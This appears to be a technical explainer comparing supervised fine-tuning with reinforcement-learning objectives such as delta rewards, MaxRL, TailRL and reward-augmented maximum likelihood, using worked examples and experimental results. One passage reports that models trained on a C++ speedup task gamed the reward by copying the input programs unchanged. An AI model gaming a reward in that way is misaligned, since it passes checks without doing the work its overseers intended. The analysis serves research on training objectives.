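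GRPO computes an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward. In a group of one, that mean is the response's own reward, so the advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Yan and colleagues avoid this by manually setting the advantage to the reward, which removes the group comparison that gives GRPO its name. The derivation also divides by $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is correct only for responses that the old policy generated, and the demonstration came from somewhere else. Dividing by the probability under its actual source, which is 1 for a point mass, would give $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ again. The logarithm appears only because the derivation treats the demonstration as if the model had written it.

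### The routes compared

The table compares each route with SFT in the four senses of "special case", for one prompt with one demonstration.

| Route | Same best policy? | Same objective value? | Same gradient? | Same training procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delta reward | Yes | No: probability, not log-probability | Same direction, but smaller by the demonstration's probability | No: RL samples responses from the policy |
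| Log of expected reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: sampling gives only a biased estimate of the log |
| Importance weight held fixed | No fixed reward to maximise | No: 1 for every policy | Yes | No: the identity averages over policy samples, which SFT never draws |
| Reward of 1 or minus infinity, with auxiliary distribution | Yes, but the policy only imitates the auxiliary distribution | Yes, after rescaling and a shift | Yes, after rescaling | Yes: the E-step returns the demonstration |
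| Lower bound | Yes under the delta reward, but not for every reward | Only where policy and source give the demonstration equal probability | Only there, up to a constant factor | Yes, for a single round of reward-weighted regression |
| First-order expansion of GRPO | Yes, once the log replaces the ratio | Approximately, near the old policy and up to a constant | Yes, at the start of each update | No: a demonstration replaces the group of samples |

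## Testing it across many prompts: average log-probability against average probability

With a single demonstration, the delta-reward update is the SFT update multiplied by the demonstration's probability, so the two objectives differ only in how fast the model learns. A real dataset has thousands of demonstrations, each with its own multiplier, and their updates all change the same weights. The multipliers therefore affect what the model learns as well as how fast.

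Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the policy's probability of success on prompt $x$, where success for now means reproducing the demonstration exactly. SFT maximises the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over prompts, and delta-reward training maximises the average of $p_\theta(x)$. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta J_{\text{delta}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\right]$$

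Suppose there are two prompts, a hard one with $p = 0.01$ and an easy one with $p = 0.9$. SFT gives their gradients weights of 100 and 1.11, a ratio of 90 to 1, while delta-reward training weights them equally. Now suppose one change to the model would raise $p$ on the hard prompt to 0.02, and another would raise $p$ on the easy prompt to 0.99. The first adds 0.005 to the average probability and the second adds 0.045, so the second is better by expected reward. But the first adds 0.35 to the average log-probability and the second adds only 0.05, so the first is better by the SFT objective.

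The two gradients can even point in opposite directions. Suppose that increasing some weight raises the probability on the hard prompt at a rate of 0.02 and lowers the one on the easy prompt at a rate of 0.05. The average probability then falls at a rate of 0.015, but the average log-probability rises at a rate of (2 − 0.056)/2 = 0.97. Gradient ascent would therefore decrease the weight if the objective were average probability and increase it if the objective were average log-probability.

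If the model can give every demonstration probability 1, the two objectives have the same best policy. If the model is too small to do that, they still agree when there is only one prompt, but they may disagree when there are several. Suppose a small model can only improve on the easy prompt by getting worse on the hard one, with $p_{\text{hard}} = (1 - p_{\text{easy}})/2$. The average probability is highest at $p_{\text{easy}} = 1$ and $p_{\text{hard}} = 0$, while the average log-probability is highest at $p_{\text{easy}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{hard}} = 0.25$. The second policy has a lower average success rate (0.375 against 0.5), but its success rate is above zero on both prompts.

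### Expected reward as the first term of a series

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the two objectives are related when rewards are 0 or 1. They start from the standard series for a logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers call this last probability pass@k and often report it for maths and coding, where a checker may be able to pick out a correct attempt. A model with $p = 0.01$ has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@16 of 14.9% and a pass@128 of 72.4%.

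The first term of the series is $-(1-p) = p - 1$, the expected reward minus 1. Up to that constant, expected reward is therefore a first-order approximation to log-likelihood, and it is accurate only near $p = 1$. On the easy prompt, the first term is −0.10 and the full logarithm is −0.105. On the hard prompt, they are −0.99 and −4.61.

Keeping the first $T$ terms gives an objective between the two. The derivative of $-(1-p)^k/k$ with respect to $p$ is $(1-p)^{k-1}$, so the weight on a prompt's $\nabla p$ is a geometric sum:

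$$w_T(p) = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}$$

The numerator is pass@T. The table shows the weight for each of the two prompts and adds GRPO, which divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With many samples, a prompt's weight under GRPO is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
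| Expected reward (T = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 16 | 14.9 | 1.11 | 13 |
| T = 128 | 72.4 | 1.11 | 65 |
| Log-likelihood (T → ∞) | 100 | 1.11 | 90 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.33 | 3 |

On hard prompts, GRPO's weighting thus falls between those of expected reward and log-likelihood. But the weight rises again as $p$ approaches 1, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 1% of the time.

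### Averaging over successes

If the demonstration is the only success, nobody needs a series, since SFT computes $\log p$ directly. The series is useful when a checker can recognise success but nobody can compute its total probability. Tajwar and colleagues call their method for this case MaxRL. It rests on an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\middle|\;y\text{ succeeds}\right]$$

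The gradient of the log success probability is the average gradient of a response's log-probability, taken over successful responses only. If the demonstration is the only successful response, this is the SFT gradient.

Both methods estimate a gradient by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt, $K$ of which succeed. REINFORCE without a baseline sums the score functions of the successful responses and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides the same sum by $K$. If one of 16 responses succeeds, REINFORCE multiplies its score function by 1/16 and MaxRL by 1. If none succeeds, both updates are zero.

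Because of those zeros, the estimator isn't unbiased for $\nabla\log p$. Whenever there is at least one success, its expected value is exactly $\nabla\log p$, and this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = w_N(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The estimator is therefore unbiased for the series cut off at $T = N$. More samples reduce noise in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but they also move MaxRL's objective closer to log-likelihood, while REINFORCE's stays fixed.

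The version that Tajwar and colleagues train with also has a baseline, and its order is $N-1$. They subtract the average score function of all $N$ samples, which has an expected value of zero, so subtracting it every time would leave the order at $N$. However, their algorithm skips the whole update, including the subtraction, for every prompt on which all the samples failed. In those all-failure groups, the average score function points towards making failures more likely and contributes $-(1-p)^{N-1}\nabla p$ to the overall expectation. The remaining groups must therefore contribute $+(1-p)^{N-1}\nabla p$, and subtracting that removes the last term of the sum for $w_N$. With 16 samples, the weight at $p = 0.01$ drops from 14.9 to 14.0. With one sample the weight is zero, as with GRPO's group of one.

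### A correct answer is not a copy

In MaxRL, a response succeeds if its final answer is right, however the model reached it. So $p$ is the total probability of all correct responses, and maximising $\log p$ maximises the likelihood of being correct, which is a different objective from maximising the likelihood of the demonstration.

Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is the demonstration. MaxRL maximises the log of their total probability, which is currently $\log 0.4$. In the limit of many samples, its gradient averages the two solutions' score functions with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. SFT uses only the second solution's score function, so it can lower the probability of the first, even though the first is also correct.

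The looser definition also makes sampling feasible. A model may get a maths problem right 1% of the time, but its probability $p$ of reproducing a 200-token demonstration could be about $10^{-60}$. For such a small $p$, the weight after $T$ terms is almost exactly $T$, so with $T = 128$ MaxRL would give the prompt a weight of 128, while SFT would give it about $10^{60}$. With an exact-copy reward, MaxRL would in practice never sample a success, and it would fail just as expected reward does. The result that RL is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood therefore doesn't imply that ordinary RL on maths problems approximates SFT on written solutions.

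### What changing the weights did in experiments

In one experiment, Tajwar and colleagues did use an exact match. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for sampling the correct label and 0 otherwise. This is the delta reward, and here one can also train on the exact log-likelihood. An untrained network picks the right label about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE stalled, with pass rates still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps, while ordinary log-likelihood training improved steadily. MaxRL approached the log-likelihood result once it had 1,024 or more samples per image. The researchers tried eight learning rates, so a badly chosen step size probably doesn't explain the gap. They caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the network started from scratch.

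The other experiments have no exact likelihood to compare with. In one, a 3-million-parameter transformer learned to find paths through text mazes, after brief supervised training to give it some initial success. In another, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct trained for 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives success rates in percent for runs with 128 samples per prompt. The PKPO method trains directly for pass@k, here with $k = 16$.

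| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL beat GRPO by 4 points with a single attempt and by 35 points with 1,024 attempts. This fits the weighting, since pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on prompts with a small but nonzero $p$. MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, the metric PKPO was optimising, by 60.3% to 53.6%. GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE with the other samples' mean reward as the baseline) reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, but MaxRL didn't overtake them until about epoch 30.

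The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 samples per prompt. On four maths benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1, and GRPO-trained models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. This advantage assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct sample. When the 4B models used their most common answer instead, MaxRL's lead was smaller on most tests, for example 74.0% against 72.4% on MATH-500. With 4,096 samples per problem, the 4B MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 maths competition at least once, while the GRPO model and the base model each solved 23.

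In the maze task, MaxRL runs with only four samples per prompt sometimes collapsed when the batches were small, possibly because of gradient noise.

### When weighting hard prompts does harm

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studies why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. For any single prompt the two gradients point the same way, so the conflict must come from averaging over prompts. The paper gives each prompt an agreement score, the inner product of its $\nabla p$ with the average $\nabla p$ over all prompts. A small step along a weighted gradient raises average success exactly when the weighted average of these scores is positive. That average is never negative when the weights are equal, but it becomes negative if the hard prompts have negative scores and are weighted heavily enough.

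They found such prompts in practice. Among 550 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved rarely or nearly always, the hard ones mostly had negative scores and the easy ones positive scores. To save computation, they used gradients for the model's final hidden layer only. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs. Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points on average, but pass@1 fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1% to 67.7%.

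The condition on agreement scores holds for any weights, including SFT's $1/p$, which violates it in the two-prompt example with opposite gradients. The experiment is weaker evidence about $1/p$, because the pass@8 weight, $8(1-p)^7$, falls from 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ to 0.0000008 at $p = 0.9$. Training for pass@8 therefore gives easy prompts almost no weight, so little prevents the model from getting worse on them, whereas $1/p$ never falls below 1.

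Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, treats the $1/p$ weight as one point on a scale of weights $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma = 1$ gives log-likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective. The estimator multiplies the average score function of the successes by a factor that depends on $K$. With one success in 16 samples, the factor is 1/16 for $\gamma = 0$, 1 for $\gamma = 1$ and 8.5 for $\gamma = 2$. Raising $\gamma$ therefore makes the update depend more on a few lucky samples, which increases its variance. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) instead gets from REINFORCE to MaxRL's weights by lowering a temperature parameter.

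Zheng also points out that a larger $\gamma$ produces larger gradients, so a comparison at one learning rate may reward the bigger step and not the better objective. To correct for this, Zheng compares steps of equal length, assuming that prompts don't interfere with one another. Let $A(\gamma)$ be the rate at which the update improves the evaluation metric and $B(\gamma)$ the squared length of the update. The gain per unit of step length is $A/\sqrt{B}$, and a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 beats MaxRL whenever

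$$\frac{B'(1)}{B(1)} > 2\,\frac{A'(1)}{A(1)}$$

An objective's gradient is its direction of steepest ascent, so the best choice for one small step is always $\gamma = 0$ if the metric is average success and $\gamma = 1$ if it is average log-probability. Any advantage of MaxRL at pass@1 therefore has to build up over many steps, and the slow start on GSM8K fits that. Tajwar and colleagues also observed that MaxRL kept finding at least one correct response on more of the training prompts, and only those prompts contribute to the gradient.

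Zheng trained no models, but Tajwar and colleagues had already tested a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. MaxRL did better than this weight on ImageNet, mazes and GSM8K, and at least as well with Qwen3-4B-Base. On current evidence, $1/p$ is a good default for rewards from a reliable checker, though the theory doesn't show that it is the best choice.

If an unreliable checker wrongly accepts one response out of 16, MaxRL gives that response 16 times the weight that REINFORCE would. In *ODRPO* (2026), where noisy automatic raters supplied the rewards, MaxRL's final training reward was 7.93 with one rater and levelled off at about 8.3 with eight or more. The paper's own method, which breaks each graded reward into parts, stayed at 8.4 or above. The two methods differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the weighting.

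### Rewards between 0 and 1

MaxRL needs a clear line between success and failure. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards by drawing that line everywhere at once. For any threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, let $p_\theta(x,\tau)$ be the probability that a response's reward exceeds $\tau$. Then

$$J_{\text{RL}} = \int_0^1 p_\theta(x,\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p_\theta(x,\tau)\,d\tau$$

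The first equation is a standard way to write an expected value, and the second puts a logarithm inside it. With rewards of 0 and 1, every threshold corresponds to the same event, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL. The series also applies to TailRL, with the expected best reward among $k$ responses replacing pass@k.

To estimate the gradient, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. Take three responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three share the credit up to 0.2, the better two share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best one gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. Their totals are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, compared with 0.07, 0.17 and 0.30 under plain REINFORCE. As in MaxRL, $N$ samples give the series cut off at $N$ terms, or at $N-1$ terms with a baseline.

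One experiment turned a supervised task into an RL task, as Barto and Dietterich said was possible. A network had to draw a box around an object in a photograph, and its reward was the overlap with the correct box. With the TailRL objective computed exactly, the network did about as well as, or better than, networks trained directly on the correct coordinates. TailRL with 16 samples per image also beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024 samples per image. All the methods used the same graded reward, so the choice between $p$ and $\log p$ mattered even when near misses earned partial credit.

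The advantage depends on how rare good responses are. Ramasubramanian and colleagues started maze training from policies that found a shortest path between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the weakest policies, but the advantage shrank as the starting success rate rose. In a task where a vision-language model had to click the right spot on a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL matched RLOO's success rate at 1,024 attempts with only 8 attempts for a 3B model and 4 for a 7B model.

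The last task was to make slow C++ programs faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input guaranteed a reward of 1. Qwen3-1.7B models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, and more than 98% of their programs were correct but no faster. The TailRL model made more mistakes, but its average reward during training reached 2.92. On average, the best of its 1,024 attempts on a test program ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

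## Testing it with several answers, finite data and smoothed targets

Many prompts have more than one good response, and a dataset may include several of them, such as different people's summaries of the same article. Let $q(y)$ be the share of a prompt's demonstrations that are response $y$. The SFT loss is then the cross-entropy between this target distribution and the policy, which is the forward KL plus the target's entropy. The policy that minimises this loss therefore gives each response the probability it has in the data.

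To extend the delta reward to several demonstrations, one can average their delta rewards. Each response then earns a reward equal to its share of the data, $r(x,y) = q(y)$, and the expected reward is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

As with any fixed reward, the expected reward is highest when the policy always produces the highest-scoring response. Here that is the most common response, the mode of $q$.

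SFT thus trains the policy to match $q$, while maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the mode of $q$. The two objectives have the same unique best policy only if $q$ is a point mass. If $q$ is uniform over several responses, matching it earns the maximum reward, but so does every other way of dividing the probability among those responses.

### Two demonstrations of A and one of B

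Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, two of answer A and one of answer B. The SFT loss is lowest when the policy gives A probability 2/3 and B probability 1/3. The summed delta rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, so that policy has an average reward of 5/3, while a policy that always answers A has an average reward of 2.

The gradients conflict too. If each answer has its own logit, the SFT update to A's logit is $2/3 - \pi(\text{A})$, which turns negative once A's probability passes 2/3. The update from the averaged delta reward is $\pi(\text{A})\,\pi(\text{B})/3$, which stays positive until B's probability reaches zero. The two updates therefore point in opposite directions whenever A's probability is between 2/3 and 1, whereas they always pointed the same way with a single demonstration.

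Taking the logarithm of expected reward reproduced SFT exactly for one demonstration, but it doesn't for these three. SFT averages the log-probabilities of the demonstrations, while this repair takes the log of their average probability, which is still highest when the policy always answers A. The minus-infinity construction of Tan and colleagues still works, but only because it treats each demonstration separately. Adding up its rewards over the three demonstrations would give both A and B minus infinity.

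More data doesn't make SFT and expected-reward maximisation agree. The averaged delta reward of a response is the fraction of demonstrations that match it, and as the dataset grows, this fraction approaches the response's probability in the population. With three million demonstrations in the same proportions, SFT still gives (2/3, 1/3) and maximising expected reward still gives (1, 0). Extra data only makes it more likely that maximising expected reward selects the most common answer in the population. If 55% of people would answer A, a sample of three has a majority for B about 43% of the time, and maximising the delta reward would then make the model answer B every time.

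Whether picking the mode makes sense depends on the task. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard result from decision theory that if only an exact match counts, the best single prediction is the most likely answer. That makes sense for recognising a handwritten digit. But suppose 1,000 people respond to a request for a poem, 990 each with a different poem and 10 with "I can't write poems". The mode is the refusal, so a policy that maximised the averaged delta reward would always refuse.

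### Whether fine-tuned models copy the spread of their data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how closely fine-tuned models match the variety of answers in a population. They used the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $q$ this is $\sum_y q(y)^2$, which is also the averaged delta reward that a policy receives by copying $q$. In the example with A, A and B, the collision probability is 5/9 for the data and 1 for a policy that always answers A, which is 1.8 times as high.

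The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive, with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to it, but rose to 2.2 times that level on the US General Social Survey before coming back down. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems, using similarity between programs instead of exact matches. Two models started out too repetitive and two too varied, and all four moved towards the human level.

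They also prove a bound that explains the trend:

$$\left|\,C(q) - C(\pi_\theta)\,\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}$$

where $C$ is the collision probability. The right-hand side contains the forward KL that SFT minimises, so a policy with a forward KL of 0.01 can differ from its target by at most 0.1 in collision probability. The averaged delta reward gives no such guarantee, because whenever $q$ has a single mode, the best policy has a collision probability of 1.

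These results are good evidence that SFT doesn't behave like mode-picking when it sees enough samples from a varied population. But the measure covers only the spread. A policy that gave A 1/3 and B 2/3 would match the collision probability of 5/9 with the two shares reversed.

### One demonstration per prompt

Most SFT datasets can't be used to tell copying the distribution of answers from picking the most likely one, because they have only one demonstration per prompt. $q$ is then a point mass on every training prompt, so both objectives have the same best policy, which reproduces each demonstration word for word. Schmidt (2019) notes in *Generalization in Generation* that only some datasets for tasks such as translation have several targets for one source sentence, and that researchers mostly use those for scoring.

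Neither objective gives credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the demonstration. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration is "The capital is Canberra." The delta reward is 0 for "It's Canberra", "It's Sydney" and a string of random letters. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish among these three either, since it depends only on the probability of the demonstration. A prompt outside the dataset has no demonstration and so no reward.

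If the model still answers new questions well, the reward can't be the reason. The ability must come from pretraining, from similar prompts sharing the same weights, and from stopping training before the model has memorised everything.

Sharing weights across prompts can also make the two objectives favour different outputs, even when each prompt has only one demonstration. The choice of objective therefore matters more for a model that generalises than for one that memorises. Suppose 300 people ask the same question in 300 different wordings, and 200 of the demonstrations answer A while 100 answer B. A model that memorises each wording can reproduce all 300 answers, which maximises both objectives. A model that treats the wordings as equivalent must give them all the same distribution. SFT would train it towards answering A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, while the delta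 reward would train it towards always answering A.

### Memorisation depends heavily on the data

If the delta reward itself limited generalisation, SFT should generalise badly on any dataset. SFT's failure on relative directions in Chu and colleagues' navigation experiment seems to fit that prediction. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that such experiments differed widely in their conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning, and another influential comparison used relatively few epochs.

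*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, when the data are suitable. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount and source of the data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalised much better when it had as many correct responses as RL did. When they matched the total number of responses that RL generates, SFT generalised as well as RL, and with a carefully mixed dataset it generalised better. None of these SFT runs gave credit to correct responses outside the data, so the lack of that credit can't by itself explain poor generalisation.

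The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which SFT on incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. In delta-reward terms, these experiments rewarded the model for reproducing wrong solutions. The survey concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may be due to unfavourable training conditions rather than a built-in limit.

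### Lost diversity when several answers are right

Board games allow a clean test because a solver can list every optimal move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. They built two kinds of dataset with the same positions and the same number of examples. If a position had three optimal moves, one dataset contained the same optimal move three times, and the other contained each of the three moves once. The target distribution was therefore a point mass in the first dataset and uniform over the optimal moves in the second.

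They sampled eight moves from each model in each of 200 test positions per game. Models trained on one move per position chose much less varied moves than the original model. When these models also wrote out their reasoning, they chose nearly the same move every time, even where several were equally good. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety on both training and new positions. Without reasoning, models trained this way often remained less accurate than the single-move models. With reasoning, their accuracy on the training positions was similar.

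A more accurate player has fewer moves to choose from, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. To allow for this, Sha and colleagues computed the highest entropy that a policy can have at a given accuracy. For a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them optimal, and a policy that plays an optimal move with probability $p$, the maximum in bits is

$$h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. With two optimal moves out of five and an accuracy of 80%, a policy could still have 1.84 bits of entropy, almost as much as a free choice among four moves. The single-move models fell well below their ceilings in the first few epochs, often long before they played accurately.

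Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, blame the loss function for this. They write that cross-entropy often makes a model concentrate on a few response patterns, which leaves less to explore in later RL, so they add a term that rewards entropy at selected tokens. After later RL, average scores on eight maths benchmarks were 2.06 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.20 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct than with standard SFT. The extra term evidently helps, but the survey and board-game experiments suggest that much of the problem lies in the data. Cross-entropy trains a model to match the spread of responses in its target, and a dataset with only one response per prompt doesn't show that spread.

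### Greedy decoding does not find the mode

The difference can disappear when people use the model with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step instead of sampling. Schmidt observes that most models for tasks such as translation use deterministic decoding like this, so they give only one output per input. If a model has learned probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for two one-token answers, A and B, it will then always answer A, as would a policy that maximises the expected delta reward.

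This fails for longer responses. Suppose a model starts its response with "The" 60% of the time and "It" 40% of the time. "The" has three equally likely continuations, and "It" has only one.

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The", first continuation | 0.2 |
| "The", second continuation | 0.2 |
| "The", third continuation | 0.2 |
| "It", only continuation | 0.4 |

Greedy decoding chooses "The" and produces a response with probability 0.2, although the most likely response has probability 0.4. If these probabilities match the data, always giving the most likely response earns an averaged delta reward of 0.4. Ordinary sampling earns $3 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.28$, and greedy decoding earns 0.2. So greedy decoding can earn less than sampling even though it removes all the variety.

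Beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, would find the best response here by keeping just two. In general it isn't guaranteed to find it either, because a good response may begin with tokens that look unpromising.

### Smoothing the target and smoothing the reward

Label smoothing spreads out a point-mass target by moving a little probability from the demonstrated answer to all the others, usually token by token. Its purpose is to keep the model from becoming overconfident. With three possible answers and A as the demonstration, a smoothed target might be $q = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$.

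For SFT, smoothing changes the best policy from (1, 0, 0) to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The loss at that policy is 0.39, the entropy of the target, and it would be infinite for a policy that always answered A. If the same numbers are used as rewards, the best policy is still (1, 0, 0). This is because a reward of 0.90 for A and 0.05 for the others equals 0.85 times the delta reward plus a constant 0.05, and the constant adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

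To get the smoothed policy out of reward maximisation, one has to change both the reward and the objective. Set the reward to $\log q(y)$ and add the policy's own entropy as a bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log q(y)\right] + H(\pi_\theta) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)$$

This is the reverse KL with its sign flipped, so its maximum is at $\pi_\theta = q$. Both changes are necessary, as the best policies for this target show:

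| Objective | Best policy for (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with target $q$ | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Expected reward, $r = q$ | (1, 0, 0) |
| Expected reward, $r = \log q$ | (1, 0, 0) |
| Expected reward plus entropy, $r = q$ | (0.54, 0.23, 0.23) |
| Expected reward plus entropy, $r = \log q$ | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |

If the target is a point mass, $\log q$ is 0 for the demonstration and minus infinity for everything else. This is the minus-infinity reward again, up to a constant.

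Cross-entropy and the last objective in the table share a best policy only if the model can represent $q$ exactly. Suppose the good answers to a question are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.49, while the mixtures "New Angeles" and "Los York" each have probability 0.01. If a model can only choose the two words independently, minimising the forward KL makes it choose each word half the time, so 50% of its answers name a city that doesn't exist. Minimising the reverse KL makes it answer "New York" 95% of the time (or "Los Angeles", depending on where training starts) and give a mixture less than 5% of the time. A language model can make the second word depend on the first, so it would avoid this failure. But no model fits every target perfectly, and where the fit falls short, the two KL directions lead to different approximations.

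### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

Label smoothing treats all wrong answers alike, even if one is a near miss and another is nonsense. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, proposed a method, RAML for short, whose target distinguishes between them. RAML starts from a graded reward $r(y, y^*)$, such as minus the number of edits that would turn $y$ into the demonstration, and converts it into a distribution:

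$$q_\tau(y\mid y^*) = \frac{e^{\,r(y,y^*)/\tau}}{Z(y^*,\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the target spreads out. If the only possible responses are the demonstration and two others, one and three edits away from it, their probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002 at $\tau = 0.5$, and 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 at $\tau = 1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the target becomes a point mass on the demonstration.

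Training then takes three steps for each example:

1. Choose a number of edits at random. The odds of each number depend on how many sentences lie at that distance, times $e^{-\text{edits}/\tau}$.
2. Make that many random edits to the demonstration.
3. Take an ordinary maximum-likelihood step, with the edited text in place of the demonstration.

The same $q_\tau$ maximises expected reward plus $\tau$ times the policy's entropy. RAML minimises the forward KL to $q_\tau$, while entropy-regularised RL minimises the reverse KL. At $\tau = 0$, RAML is exactly SFT, so SFT belongs to a family of methods that use a reward. But as in the framework of Tan and colleagues, the reward only determines which texts the model imitates.

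RAML was also appealing in practice because it draws its samples from a fixed distribution, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. It could train a model from random weights, whereas earlier attempts to train such models directly on reward started from a network already trained with maximum likelihood, because a random network almost never produces anything worth rewarding.

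Norouzi and colleagues tested it on the recurrent networks of the time. In phone recognition (transcribing speech sound by sound), the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four runs. The best temperature was 0.9, at which the network was hardly ever trained on a correct transcript. A 20-sound transcript commonly had 5 to 9 edits. In English–French translation, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose slightly, from 36.5 to 36.9. In both tasks, results got worse again at higher temperatures.

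### The objection about RAML's decision boundary

Ma and colleagues asked what RAML learns when the same input appears with different correct answers. If a model must make one prediction, it should choose the one with the highest average reward over the possible true answers. Averaging the rewards before exponentiating them gives a target that favours this prediction. RAML instead exponentiates the rewards for each demonstration and then averages the resulting targets, which can favour a different prediction.

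Suppose the true label is A in 40% of cases and B in 60%, and that the reward is 3 for correctly predicting A, 1 for correctly predicting B and 0 for a mistake. Always predicting A gives an average reward of 1.2 and always predicting B gives 0.6, so A is the better choice. At $\tau = 0.5$, RAML turns each demonstration of A into a target with 0.998 on A, and each demonstration of B into a target with 0.119 on A. The weighted average is 0.47, so the model gives B the higher probability and predicts the worse label. At $\tau = 1$ the average is 0.54, and the model predicts A. This fits a bound proved by Ma and colleagues, under which the difference between RAML's target and the correct one shrinks as the temperature rises. But a very high temperature doesn't help, because the target becomes nearly uniform and carries little information.

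The objection is mathematically right, but in the one realistic test, on a dataset with at least five captions per image, the corrected method did not clearly improve on RAML. The two methods are identical when each input has only one answer.

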